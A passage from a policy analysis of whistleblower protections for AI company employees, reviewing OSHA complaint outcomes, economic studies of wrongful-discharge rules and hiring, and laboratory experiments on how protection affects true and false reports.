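| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Generally three years to sue in state court | Lost pay, compensation, court orders, legal costs |
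| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers | Federal officials, Congress, certain people in the company | Probably 90 days to complain; court after 180 days | Old job, double back pay, compensation, legal costs |

### What happens to the complaints

The Department of Labor received 14,125 whistleblower complaints in the year to September 2025. OSHA reports in its 2027 budget request that it opened cases on 3,352 of them and completed 3,245 investigations. It screens out most complaints at the start, often because they belong with another agency.

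In the year to September 2023, the latest with a breakdown by statute, OSHA made 3,649 determinations and found merit in 23 of them, or 0.6%. It dismissed 2,154 complaints, employees withdrew 562, and 42 moved to federal court. The other 868 ended in settlements. The four laws most relevant here produced only five merit findings: none in 16 nuclear cases, two in 66 aviation cases, one in 177 railroad cases and two in 114 Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

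Numbers that small jump around from year to year, so the next table adds up six years, from October 2017 to September 2023.

| Law | Determinations | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 17 (11%) | 6 (4%) |
| Aviation | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 60 (12%) | None |
| Rail | 1,318 | 20 (2%) | 168 (13%) | 895 (68%) | 113 (9%) | 122 (9%) |
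| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 83 (10%) | 89 (11%) |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 203 (1%) | 4,570 (24%) | 10,808 (57%) | 3,097 (16%) | 325 (2%) |

An employee who files a complaint is therefore very unlikely to get a finding in her favour, but has roughly a one-in-four chance of a settlement. The figures don't include the results of hearings, which an employee can get by objecting to the dismissal of her complaint, or of cases that moved to court. Trevor Murray's case against UBS, for example, would not count as a win even though a jury found for him, because he took it to court when the department failed to decide it in time.

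About one in nine Sarbanes-Oxley cases moved to court, compared with one in fifty across all the laws combined. Employees at public companies are often well paid, so they can afford lawyers and have more to gain from a jury. AI engineers would probably act similarly, in which case the department would decide relatively few of the largest AI claims.

### Why a low success rate is hard to interpret

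The outcomes of complaints don't show how many employees had good cases. In a pattern close to the real one, companies settle 25 of every 100 complaints, investigators find merit in one, and the other 74 fail. Perhaps only 26 employees had good cases, and companies settled 25 of them because they expected to lose. But the figures would be the same if 60 employees had good cases and investigators wrongly rejected 34 of them, or wore those employees down until they withdrew.

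A settlement doesn't show that the employee's claim was strong, because companies also pay small sums to end weak claims that would cost more to fight. The amounts would help, since a payment of two years' salary suggests that the company feared losing, but OSHA's tables don't include them.

Some evidence suggests that investigators missed good cases. The Department of Labor's inspector general examined investigations from the year to October 2009 and found that about 80% failed at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. A poor investigation can still reach the right answer, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many outcomes were wrong. But a dismissal from that period isn't proof of a bad claim.

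Investigations are still slow. The nuclear law gives investigators 30 days, and AIR21 gives them 60. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the average pending investigation was 151 days old, down from the year before. OSHA now wants to move enforcement of the 24 whistleblower laws that don't concern workplace safety to a new Office of Civil Rights, arguing that they have slowed its main work. If AI complaints went to the same investigators, they would join this backlog, and few of the investigators would know how to interpret a model's test results.

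### Studies of who wins

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 Department of Labor decisions from Sarbanes-Oxley's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law too strictly and sometimes misapplied it, which supports the view that good claims were failing.

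The share of Sarbanes-Oxley cases in which OSHA found merit fell further, from 3% (eight of 268) in the 2005 budget year to 1% between 2018 and 2023, even though Congress widened the law in 2010. Over the same period, settlements rose from 11% of cases (29) to 19%. The combined share of cases ending in a merit finding or a settlement therefore rose from 14% to about 21%, so the law may have become more useful to employees despite the drop in merit findings.

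The largest international comparison is *Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021), from the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers. It looked for retaliation cases in 37 countries with national whistleblower laws and found no published decisions in 22 of them. In the other 15, employees won 80 of the 379 cases that tribunals decided on the merits, or 21%.

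American employees in the private sector did somewhat better. In the one year the study covers, they won five of 16 decisions on the merits, or about 31%. Counting cases that failed on procedural grounds, they won five of 29, or 17%. With so few cases, one more win would have raised the first figure by six percentage points. British employees won 31 of 224 cases over a year, or about 14%.

The study also scored each country's laws against 20 good practices. American law met 16 of them, tying for first place, yet fewer than one in ten American whistleblowers won their cases, counting government employees. Feinstein and colleagues warn that their figures understate the laws' value, because many employees win settlements they could not have got without a right to sue. They also found that some employees who won their cases ended up worse off overall, after high legal costs, long delays and small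 awards.

### What carries over to AI

The complaint procedure would carry over easily to AI companies. Judges have years of experience deciding whether a manager fired someone because of a report, and that question is much the same at an AI company as at a railroad.

The older laws are mostly backed by a regulator that can act on a report, which AI mostly lacks. The NRC can send inspectors into a reactor, and the SEC can demand a company's accounts. An engineer at an AI company may keep her job after warning an official, but the official may have no rules to enforce and no staff to test the model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Department of Commerce part of this role, but it is still a bill. New York's new office and California's Attorney General have only begun to build that capacity.

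A regulator isn't enough by itself. The FAA found no violation in over 90% of the 728 whistleblower complaints it received from 2020 to 2023, according to a Seattle Times analysis described in Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*. Nearly four in ten never reached the fact-finding stage. As with retaliation cases, the totals don't show how many of the complaints were sound.

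Officials also need enough staff to find the sound reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The agency can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year. An AI office with one or two experts could not cope with even a small fraction of this volume. That is a reason to hire more experts, and perhaps to wait until then to offer rewards.

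AI has few rules, which strengthens the case for protecting reports of danger as well as reports of violations. The aviation law covers only violations, but it still protects airline mechanics because they have thousands of rules to cite. AI engineers have a handful, most of them about publishing and following the company's own plans. If Congress protected only reports of violations, as Obernolte and Trahan's draft mostly does, AI engineers would have much less protection than airline mechanics get from similar wording.

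### Did hiring fall?

No published study appears to have measured whether nuclear plants, airlines, railroads or public companies hired fewer people because of these laws. Such a study would be hard to do now because other events around the same time could also have affected hiring. The Three Mile Island accident disrupted the nuclear industry less than five months after Congress protected its workers. The attacks of September 2001 came a year and a half after AIR21. Sarbanes-Oxley imposed expensive accounting controls alongside its whistleblower rules, and a deep recession began four months after Congress strengthened the rail law in August 2007. The whistleblower law would be one of the less likely causes of any fall in employment in these industries.

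The number of rail cases gives a rough idea of the possible burden on AI companies. OSHA opened 134 rail cases in 2023, and the biggest freight railroads alone employ more than 100,000 people, so there was less than one case for every 700 workers. At that rate, an AI company with 5,000 employees would face about seven cases a year. If each cost $1 million, the figure assumed earlier for a claim, that would be about $1,400 per employee, which is very little compared with an engineer's pay. Many of the rail cases concern workers who reported their own injuries, which would seldom happen at an AI company.

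This comparison could still understate the burden on AI companies. Most railroad workers belong to unions, whose contracts already limit dismissals and give workers another way to challenge them. A whistleblower law therefore changes less for a railroad than for an employer that can normally dismiss people at will. AI engineers also have more money at stake than railroad workers and can more easily afford to sue. The rail figures suggest a large effect on hiring is unlikely, but they can't rule one out.

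## Do protections make companies hire less?

Nobody appears to have measured hiring under a whistleblower law for AI. SB 53's rules took effect only in January 2026 and cover a handful of companies. No study seems to have examined whether the EU Directive, or any state's general whistleblower statute, changed how many people employers hire. The nearest evidence comes from American court rulings, mostly from the 1980s, that made it riskier for employers to dismiss people.

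Economic theory doesn't settle whether protections reduce employment. An employer that finds dismissals expensive will hire fewer people but also dismiss fewer, so employment can rise or fall at first. Over a longer period, it should fall if the protection raises employers' costs without making anyone more productive. But lower pay can offset the cost. If a law costs a company $1,000 a year per engineer, and engineers value the protection enough to accept $1,000 less in annual pay, the company has no reason to hire fewer of them.

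### Rulings that weakened at-will employment

In the 1970s and 1980s most state courts adopted at least one of three exceptions to at-will employment:

- The public-policy exception protects jury service and refusing to lie under oath as well as reports of wrongdoing.
- Under the implied-contract exception, an employer that has led its staff to expect lasting jobs may fire them only for good cause. In *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (1980), a dismissed worker won because the company's own handbook promised this.
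- Under the good-faith exception, an employer may not fire someone to avoid paying a benefit she has earned. In *Fortune v. National Cash Register* (1977), the company had fired a salesperson just before a large commission was due.

States adopted these exceptions in different years, so economists can compare states almost as they would in an experiment. If employment grows by 1% in a state that has just adopted an exception and by 2% in states that haven't, the exception may have reduced the state's employment by about 1%. The comparison works only if employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the exception.

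### Why three studies disagreed

James Dertouzos and Lynn Karoly of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the most alarming estimate in 1992. They calculated that exceptions allowing punitive damages, usually the public-policy and good-faith ones, cut a state's employment by 3%, about as much as a 10% tax on wages. Exceptions allowing damages only for economic losses cut it by another 1–2%. Reason's *It Doesn't Work* (1992) publicised the study, including its finding that California juries awarded $700,000 on average. Pete Wilson cited the research when he ran for governor of California.

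The estimate is hard to reconcile with the direct costs of litigation. *The End of Employment-at-Will* (Dertouzos 1988) put the annual cost of jury trials at about $2.56 per worker, and the average legal cost of dismissing an at-will employee at about $200. The average American worker earned roughly $19,000 that year, so a 10% tax would have cost about $1,900, more than 700 times as much as the trials. Employers also pay for settlements and paperwork, and they keep some people they would rather dismiss. These other costs would have to be enormous to explain the difference, unless employers greatly overestimated the danger from lawsuits.

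In *The Employment Consequences of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, Autor, Donohue and Schwab traced Dertouzos and Karoly's large estimate to their method. Dertouzos and Karoly worried that a state's economy might influence whether its courts adopted an exception. So they replaced the actual rulings with a prediction of how likely each state was to have an exception, based mainly on whether neighbouring states had one and whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which limits the power of unions.

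Both of these largely separate the South from the rest of the country. Southern courts adopted fewer exceptions and adopted them later, and 85% of Southern states had right-to-work laws, compared with 25% elsewhere. Southern employment had also been growing faster for six decades, partly because of air conditioning. Dertouzos and Karoly therefore seem to have blamed the exceptions for a gap in growth that began long before courts adopted them. When Autor and colleagues repeated the analysis and allowed each state its own growth trend, the estimated losses shrank by about 60% and were no longer statistically significant. They also found more than a dozen mistakes in the list of neighbouring states.

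Miles (2000), in *Common Law Exceptions to Employment at Will and U.S. Labor Markets*, used data from 1965 to 1994 and found no effect on employment or unemployment. His result depends on the date assigned to each exception. He took his dates from David Walsh and Joshua Schwarz, who had picked the case that best explained each new rule. Courts often explain a rule fully only years after announcing it. If a court announced an exception in 1981, employers cut back in 1982, and the court explained it fully in 1986, anyone who dated the exception to 1986 would compare two periods of lower employment and see no change.

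Autor and colleagues instead looked for the first ruling that would have led a lawyer to write to warn clients. Their list differed from Walsh and Schwarz's in 29 of 150 possible places. When they corrected only the six most important differences, the implied-contract exception was associated with a statistically significant loss of about 0.7%.

*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), the fullest study by Autor, Donohue and Schwab, used monthly surveys of about 100,000 adults from 1978 to 1999. It measured how employment and wages changed from the two years before each ruling to the second and third years after it, relative to states that adopted no exception during that time. The implied-contract exception reduced the share of people in work by 0.8–1.7%. If 70% of a state's adults had jobs before the ruling, about 69% had them afterwards. Wages didn't measurably change.

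The loss had roughly halved by the sixth and seventh years and was no longer statistically significant. Employers may have overreacted at first because journals for lawyers and personnel managers exaggerated the threat. They may also have learned to avoid promises, for example by having new staff sign a form acknowledging that the company could dismiss them at will.

### The result for the public-policy exception

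The public-policy exception matters most for whistleblowers because it is the one exception that covers reports of wrongdoing. Autor and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on employment. When they studied it on its own, it was associated with a 0.07% or 0.23% drop in employment, depending on whether they allowed for regional trends, and neither figure is statistically significant.

The table gives their estimates when they studied all three exceptions together and allowed for regional trends. Year 0 is the first twelve months after the ruling. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

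| Period after the ruling | Implied-contract exception | Public-policy exception |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | −1.4% (−2.3% to −0.6%) | −0.1% (−1.0% to +0.8%) |
| Years 4 and 5 | −1.4% (−2.7% to −0.1%) | −0.2% (−1.3% to +0.9%) |
| Years 6 and 7 | −0.8% (−2.1% to +0.5%) | +0.2% (−0.9% to +1.2%) |

These ranges are wide. In a state with five million workers, the first range for the public-policy exception runs from a loss of 50,000 jobs to a gain of 40,000. A 3% loss like the one Dertouzos and Karoly described is therefore very unlikely, but a 1% loss remains possible.

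A few results do suggest job losses. Among women under 40 with some college education, employment fell by a statistically significant 1.2% in the second and third years after courts adopted the public-policy exception. But Autor and colleagues tested eight groups, and with eight independent tests there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. For men under 40 with some college education, a group that includes many AI engineers, the estimated effect was almost zero. Some of their analyses of yearly data also show a significant fall in employment, but they trust these less because slow trends within states can distort them.

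The estimated effect also depends on when states adopted the public-policy exception. Employment seems to have fallen in states that adopted it between 1984 and 1987, and to have risen by as much as 2.2% in states that adopted it between 1988 and 1992. A rule against firing people for jury service is unlikely to have created that many jobs, so something else probably caused the increase.

### How far the rulings resemble AI whistleblower law

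Whistleblower statutes and the public-policy exception forbid dismissal only for certain reasons, so an employer can still dismiss people for poor work or to save money. The implied-contract exception can go much further and require good cause for every dismissal in a company. The smaller estimate, for the public-policy exception, is therefore the better guide to what an AI whistleblower law would do.

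The public-policy exception is an imperfect guide to the effects of an AI whistleblower law. Successful public-policy cases were rare, partly because courts usually required the employer to have violated a clear legislative command. The federal AI bill also covers dangers that break no law, and its contributing-factor test favours employees. Its "substantial and specific danger" standard is vaguer than a rule against firing someone for refusing to commit perjury. The implied-contract exception probably alarmed employers partly because they couldn't tell which promises a court would enforce, so an AI law with an unclear danger standard might cause a similar overreaction in its first years.

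On the other hand, the early rulings often gave rights to employees who had few. Californians already have the public-policy exception and section 1102.5, so SB 53 adds less to an employer's risk than those rulings did.

How much staff earn probably affects that risk more than the wording does. In California in the 1980s, more than half of the people who sued over wrongful dismissal were executives or managers, and plaintiffs typically earned far more than the median worker, as AI engineers do. Autor and colleagues found signs that, after a few years, the implied-contract exception reduced employment most among older and better-educated people, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. For people on welfare, by contrast, Dertouzos and Karoly (1998) calculated in *The Implications of Employment Liability for Welfare Reform* that fear of lawsuits was probably not a major factor in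 whether firms hired them.

### Contractors and mass layoffs

A company that worries about dismissing employees can give the work to temporary or outside workers instead. Miles found that temporary employment rose by 15% after states adopted an exception, and the implied-contract exception seems to have caused most of the rise. Autor's *Outsourcing at Will* (2003) explains this with a model in which employers outsource the jobs that need the least knowledge of their business. At an AI company, that might mean outsourcing routine attempts to make a model misbehave while permanent staff design the safety tests.

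SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, which makes hiring them instead of employees slightly more attractive. The federal bill would protect a tester hired either way.

Employers may also change how they dismiss people. In *The Unintended Consequences of the '91 Civil Rights Act*, Oyer and Schaefer (2003) found that after Congress strengthened the law against discrimination in 1991, mass layoffs came to account for a larger share of lost jobs among workers the law protected, but not among unprotected workers. An engineer who loses her job along with 200 colleagues will struggle to show that the company singled her out. If AI companies responded to whistleblower laws this way, total employment might barely change, but dissenters could still lose their jobs.

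### Productivity and innovation

Protection could also affect companies' productivity. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), Autor, Kerr and Kugler combined the dates of the court rulings with data on individual workplaces. After states adopted exceptions, employers changed the size of their workforce less and fewer new firms opened. Manufacturing plants used more capital per worker, and their total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) fell. But employment also grew strongly after the rulings, which the theory doesn't predict, and the economists called their findings tentative.

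Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, found that innovation and the creation of new firms increased under laws against dismissing employees in bad faith. They argue that an employee with a risky idea has to worry that the company will deny her a fair share of the gains once the idea works. The laws make that harder, so she puts more effort into the idea, and the company has more reason to invest in risky projects. The increase in new firms conflicts with Autor, Kerr and Kugler's finding that fewer opened.

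The problem Acharya and colleagues describe exists in AI. Devin Kim, for example, alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. But a whistleblower law protects such employees only if they have reported something, so it probably wouldn't encourage much innovation in this way. It probably wouldn't reduce productivity much either, since it doesn't restrict most dismissals.

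### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The strongest evidence that a job protection can hurt the people it protects comes from the Americans with Disabilities Act, whose employment rules took effect in 1992. The Act bars employers from discriminating against disabled people in hiring, firing and pay. It also requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, such as changing someone's equipment or hours.

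In *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, Acemoglu and Angrist (2001) used national survey data to compare the employment of disabled people and others before and after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. Employment fell sharply among disabled men of working age and disabled women under 40. It fell further in states where people filed more discrimination charges under the Act, as one would expect if employers feared lawsuits. Acemoglu and Angrist didn't think the rise in disability benefit claims at the time explained the whole fall.

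Autor and colleagues point out that a law that takes effect nationwide at once is hard to study because no state remains unaffected. Jolls and Prescott (2004) used differences in earlier state laws, some of which resembled the Americans with Disabilities Act while others banned discrimination but didn't require accommodation. They concluded that the fall in disabled people's employment just after the Act took effect came from the duty to accommodate disabled workers, not from the cost of firing them. Whistleblower laws don't require a company to buy equipment or redesign a job for someone who might later report a danger.

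The disability research still suggests a possible problem in California, because employers can most easily avoid a legal risk when it comes from a group they can identify before hiring. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code gives its extra rights only to employees with certain safety responsibilities, so a company trying to limit its legal risk could create fewer safety posts or leave those responsibilities out of job descriptions. New York's section 740 protects every employee, so a company there would not reduce its risk under that law by hiring a training engineer instead of a safety tester.

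Protecting only some employees costs employers less in total, but it makes the people whose work matters most for safety more expensive to employ. SB 53's other duties limit the effect on hiring, because a large developer needs staff to assess risks and write the reports that the state requires.

### What claims would cost per employee

The expected cost of claims for a single hire, worked out earlier, can also be expressed as a share of pay by multiplying the yearly chance of a claim by its average cost and dividing by a year's pay.

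The claim rates and costs below are assumptions. One claim a year per 700 employees is roughly the rate at the railroads. Pay is assumed to be $557,000, the reported median for engineers at Anthropic. The last column assumes that a 10% rise in labour costs reduces employment by 3%, the ratio in Dertouzos and Karoly's estimate.

| Scenario | Claims per year | Average cost of a claim | Yearly cost per employee | Share of pay | Jobs lost |
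|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company of 5,000, few claims | 1 per 2,000 employees | $300,000 | $150 | 0.03% | Fewer than 1 |
| Company of 5,000, railroad rate | 1 per 700 | $1 million | $1,430 | 0.3% | 4 |
| Company of 5,000, very large equity awards | 1 per 700 | $10 million | $14,300 | 2.6% | 38 |
| Company of 5,000, many expensive claims | 1 per 100 | $3 million | $30,000 | 5.4% | 81 |
| Safety team of 200, frequent claims | 1 per 50 | $2 million | $40,000 | 7.2% | 4 |
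| Safety team of 200, constant litigation | 1 per 20 | $3 million | $150,000 | 27% | 16 |

At $1 million a claim, the cost would reach 5% of pay only if one employee in 36 brought a claim every year, or about 140 claims a year at a company of 5,000. The public record contains only a handful of suits against all AI companies combined. Arbitration keeps some disputes out of that record, but it is very unlikely to keep out hundreds.

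A large effect on hiring is more plausible for safety staff alone. In a team of 200, five or six claims a year would bring the cost to 5% of pay. One bitter dispute over a launch could produce that many claims, but such disputes would have to recur every year to keep the cost that high.

The value of employees' equity could matter more than the number of claims. If a few engineers could each win $10 million in lost shares, the average cost would rise even though claims stayed rare.

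The table probably overstates the cost to a company that obeys the law, because it includes claims that employees could already bring under section 1102.5. Large awards also go mainly to people whose employers retaliated. A company that doesn't retaliate would avoid most of that cost, but it would still have to defend itself against weak claims and would sometimes lose a case it should have won.

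The table leaves out the cost of managers being afraid to fire people. A manager who keeps a weak engineer for an extra year because he fears a lawsuit spends $557,000 on her pay, more than half the cost of an average claim in the railroad scenario. Nobody knows how often this happens, but if ten managers did it for every claim brought, the law would cost the company several times as much as the table suggests, even allowing for some useful work from the engineers.

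A start-up with 20 employees, by contrast, might go years without a claim and then receive one for $3 million that it can't pay. SB 53's whistleblower rules would rarely apply to such a company, but the federal bill has no minimum company size. Insurance against employment claims, which became common in the 1990s, can spread the risk. A specialist told Autor and colleagues that a state's wrongful-dismissal laws were an important factor in setting premiums.

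### Do companies hire known whistleblowers?

Even if a law left total hiring unchanged, companies might refuse to hire people who had blown the whistle in an earlier job. Eisenstadt and Pacella (2018), in *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, argue that federal law largely fails to address this problem. The main civil rights statutes protect job applicants as well as employees, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Dodd-Frank Act and the False Claims Act (which covers fraud against the government) don't protect applicants with a history of whistleblowing.

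Eisenstadt and Pacella describe Sherron Watkins, a vice president of Enron who warned its chairman about irregular accounts. The chairman asked the company's law firm how he could fire her. In 2014 she said that people treated "whistleblower" as another word for "troublemaker", which made it hard for her to work in corporate America again. Eisenstadt and Pacella also cite a study in which two-thirds of people who had reported wrongdoing inside their organisations ended up on industry blacklists.

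Figures like this can exaggerate the penalty for reporting, because the worst cases attract the most attention. They also don't show what would have happened to similar people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Employers are wary of anyone another company has dismissed, and protection against dismissal may make them warier, because it makes a hiring mistake harder to correct. Kugler and Saint-Paul (2004), whose results Autor and colleagues summarise, found that unemployed people became less likely to find work after states adopted the exceptions, particularly the implied-contract exception. A strong law makes dismissals more expensive, so it could hurt a whistleblower who has already lost her job.

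A laboratory experiment gives cleaner evidence that people avoid those who report wrongdoing. In *Nobody Likes a Rat* (2013), Reuben and Stephenson let members of small groups lie for money and let others in the group report them. When the groups could choose their own members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies. Even groups in which nobody lied did this. The stakes were small and no law protected anyone, so the experiment can't show how an AI company would treat an experienced engineer who had reported a former employer. But it does suggest that even a company with nothing to hide might reject her.

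Fear of being rejected by employers can keep people from reporting wrongdoing, whether or not the fear is justified. Eisenstadt asked 22 business students what they would do if their employer planned to sell land without revealing that it contained toxic waste. Only one said they would report it, and nearly all said they were influenced most by the fear of losing their job and not finding another. One class discussion is weak evidence, but these students already expected this penalty despite having little work experience.

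Some laws protect job seekers better than the federal statutes Eisenstadt and Pacella criticise. The EU Directive treats industry-wide blacklisting as retaliation (Bigus and Momsen 2023, *Whistleblowing: Legal Provisions, Theory and Empirical Evidence*). California's Labor Code protects job applicants as well as employees (section 98.6) and forbids employers to punish an employee for a report she made in a former job (section 1102.5).

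The federal AI bill bans blacklisting but doesn't list job applicants among the people it protects. An engineer who blew the whistle could sue her old company for warning other employers against her, but she probably couldn't sue a new company that decided not to interview her after reading about her in a newspaper. Congress could add applicants to the bill, though retaliation would still be hard to prove.

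Fear of claims alone is a weak reason to reject a known whistleblower. If she were ten times as likely as her colleagues to bring a claim, the expected cost of her claims in the railroad scenario would be about $14,300 a year, or 2.6% of her pay. A company that wanted her skills would accept that. If it rejects her anyway, it is more likely to be worried about leaks or loyalty, and weaker legal protection wouldn't remove those worries.

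### Why headcounts since January 2026 can't settle the matter

Comparing AI companies' hiring before and after SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect is unlikely to show what the rules did to hiring. Hiring also depends on revenue, investment, mergers and how much work the companies give to AI, and these can change it far more in a year than a whistleblower law is likely to. Suppose a company of 5,000 would have grown to 7,000 without the law, and the law made that total 1% smaller. The company would still grow by almost 39%, to 6,930 employees, and one cancelled project could easily account for the 70 missing jobs.

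SB 53 also lacks a good comparison group. Autor and colleagues could study 34 states that adopted the public-policy exception at various times, but SB 53 took effect on a single day and applies to a few companies, most of them based in the same state. Smaller developers fall outside section 1107.1, but they differ from OpenAI and Google in almost everything else that affects hiring. If the large companies shrank, the law might not be the cause, and if they grew, it might still have slowed their growth slightly.

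More detailed records would be more useful than headcounts. Because section 1107.1 protects only safety staff employed directly by a company, its effect on hiring should appear as fewer safety jobs relative to other jobs at the same company, or as more safety work for contractors. Insurance premiums could show whether insurers expect more claims. Researchers could also compare hiring before and after Illinois's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report dangers, so even a careful study might find little change.

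## Do protections bring true reports, weak claims or harder dismissals?

Hiring records can help show the drawbacks of a whistleblower law, but not whether it leads to true warnings. This is hard to study in real companies because researchers see only the wrongdoing that somebody uncovered. They rarely know how many employees noticed a danger and kept quiet, or how many reports had no basis. In a laboratory experiment, they know who broke the rules and who told the truth, but the stakes are small and the participants are usually students.

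### Employers, employees and prosecutors in the laboratory

Mechtenberg and colleagues recruited 648 people at the University of Hamburg and paid them €21 each on average. The participants played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. A round had four steps:

1. The employer learns whether the employee is productive, then decides whether to break a law that protects the bystander. Breaking it earns the employer 50 points. It costs the bystander 70, or 50 if the prosecutor uncovers it.
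2. The employee decides whether to report the employer. She can also report an employer who has done nothing wrong.
3. The prosecutor learns only whether there was a report, and decides whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth, and a guilty employer pays a fine of 60.
4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee. A productive employee produces 80 points, an unproductive one 30 and a replacement 70. The employee earns 40 if she stays and nothing if she goes.

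In the first version of the game, the employer could dismiss anyone. In the second, the employer could not dismiss an employee who had filed a report, whether true or false. Each version had 120 participants.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% |
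| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Wrongdoing that prosecutors missed | 29% | 38% |
| Employers who broke the law, with a productive employee | 42% | 56% |
| Employers who broke the law, with an unproductive employee | 38% | 39% |

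Protection clearly produced more true reports. Without it, employers dismissed 30% of productive employees who reported and 1% of those who stayed silent. Employers lost 10 points each time they dismissed a productive employee, so they probably dismissed those who reported out of revenge.

False reports rose even more, especially among unproductive employees. Employers dismissed nearly all of these employees when they could, and an employee could prevent dismissal by filing a report, which was free. Theory predicted that protection would still help prosecutors catch more wrongdoing and discourage employers from breaking the law, but neither happened. Employers with productive staff broke the law more often, but the increase was not statistically significant.

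### Why prosecutors ignored more reports

The prosecutors' pay explains much of this. A prosecutor who investigated lost 10 points if the employer was guilty and 20 if the employer was innocent. A prosecutor who ignored a report lost 20 points if the employer was guilty and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance that a report is true, a prosecutor loses 20 − 10*p* points on average by investigating and 20*p* by ignoring the report. Prosecutors therefore lose fewer points on average by investigating only when *p* is above two-thirds.

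Without protection, 71% of reports were true, just enough to make investigating worthwhile. With protection, the share fell to 58%, and a prosecutor who cared only about points should have ignored every report. Most prosecutors investigated anyway, perhaps to help the bystander.

A 2017 draft of the study attributed the missing benefits to fraudulent claims, but the final version, from 2020, concludes that these claims were only part of the cause. That conclusion is based on two further versions of the game, in which a report protected the employee only if the prosecutor investigated it. In one, the investigation also had to find wrongdoing, so a false report gained the employee nothing.

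| | Protection if the prosecutor investigates | Protection only if the investigation finds wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| True reports, productive employees | 81% | 80% |
| True reports, unproductive employees | 90% | 92% |
| False reports, productive employees | 27% | 5% |
| False reports, unproductive employees | 72% | 19% |
| Reports that were true | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 79% | 79% |

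The stricter rule removed most false reports and hardly any true ones, yet prosecutors investigated no more often. Under that rule, 76% of reports were true and prosecutors investigated 79%, whereas in the game without protection they investigated 93% even though only 71% were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors trust reports from protected employees too little, even when few are false.

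An official might react the same way to a safety tester who is about to lose her job. But the prosecutors in Hamburg had only the existence of a report to judge by, whereas a tester can hand over logs. An official who understands the logs doesn't have to guess at her motives.

### When replacements are no better

In the last two versions of the game, a replacement produced only 30 points, the same as an unproductive employee, so the employer no longer had a business reason to dismiss anybody. Without protection, employers dismissed 77% of the unproductive employees who reported but only 18% of those who stayed silent, which made silence much more attractive.

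Protection then had a larger effect on true reports. The rate rose from 48% to 95% among unproductive employees and from 52% to 92% among productive ones. Employers with unproductive staff also broke the law less often, a statistically significant drop from 50% to 32%. Prosecutors again investigated only 65% of reports from protected employees, which hurt detection as before.

This version may be closer to an AI company that can't easily replace its engineers. But false reports rose from about 5% to 48% among productive employees and from 6% to 61% among unproductive ones, even though few of them needed protection from dismissal. Apparently many participants would take free insurance even if it meant accusing an innocent employer.

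Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports outside the laboratory because real employees have to think about future jobs and what colleagues think of them. Real protection is also much weaker than in the experiment, where participants could not lose their jobs after reporting. A whistleblower law only forbids dismissing someone *because* she reported. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives, but its percentages would be poor forecasts for an AI company.

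### What happens to trust

Protection might also damage cooperation between managers and staff. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) tested this with 147 students in Hamburg. A manager could embezzle 50 points, which made a third party lose 90, and an employee could report it. A report automatically triggered an investigation, in which even an innocent manager lost 10 points.

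The manager and the employee then played a trust game. The manager could give the employee up to 60 points, which the experimenter tripled, and the employee chose how much to give back. A manager who expected nothing back could keep the points or take up to 30 from the employee.

Wallmeier compared two kinds of protection. With immunity, the manager could not take points from an employee who had reported. With anonymity, the manager learned about a report only after the trust game ended.

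| | Neither | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees willing to report real embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees willing to report an innocent manager | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Managers who gave the employee points | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

Here protection did deter wrongdoing, probably because every report led to an investigation. Immunity reduced embezzlement significantly, and adding immunity to anonymity reduced it further. Anonymity alone had no statistically significant effect on any of the four measures.

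With both protections, only 14% of reports were true (8 of every 58), compared with roughly three-quarters when employees had neither. The share was low partly because many employees filed false reports and partly because there was very little embezzlement left to report. A whistleblower law may therefore make an industry more honest even when most of the resulting complaints are baseless, which is another reason not to judge such laws by the low success rate of complaints to the Labor Department.

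When immunity was added to anonymity, the share of managers who trusted their employee with points fell by half, from 34% to 17% (last row). Wallmeier thinks managers treated silence about embezzlement as a sign of loyalty, which employees could no longer show once managers stopped embezzling. Managers who had recently seen an employee keep quiet were indeed more likely to cooperate.

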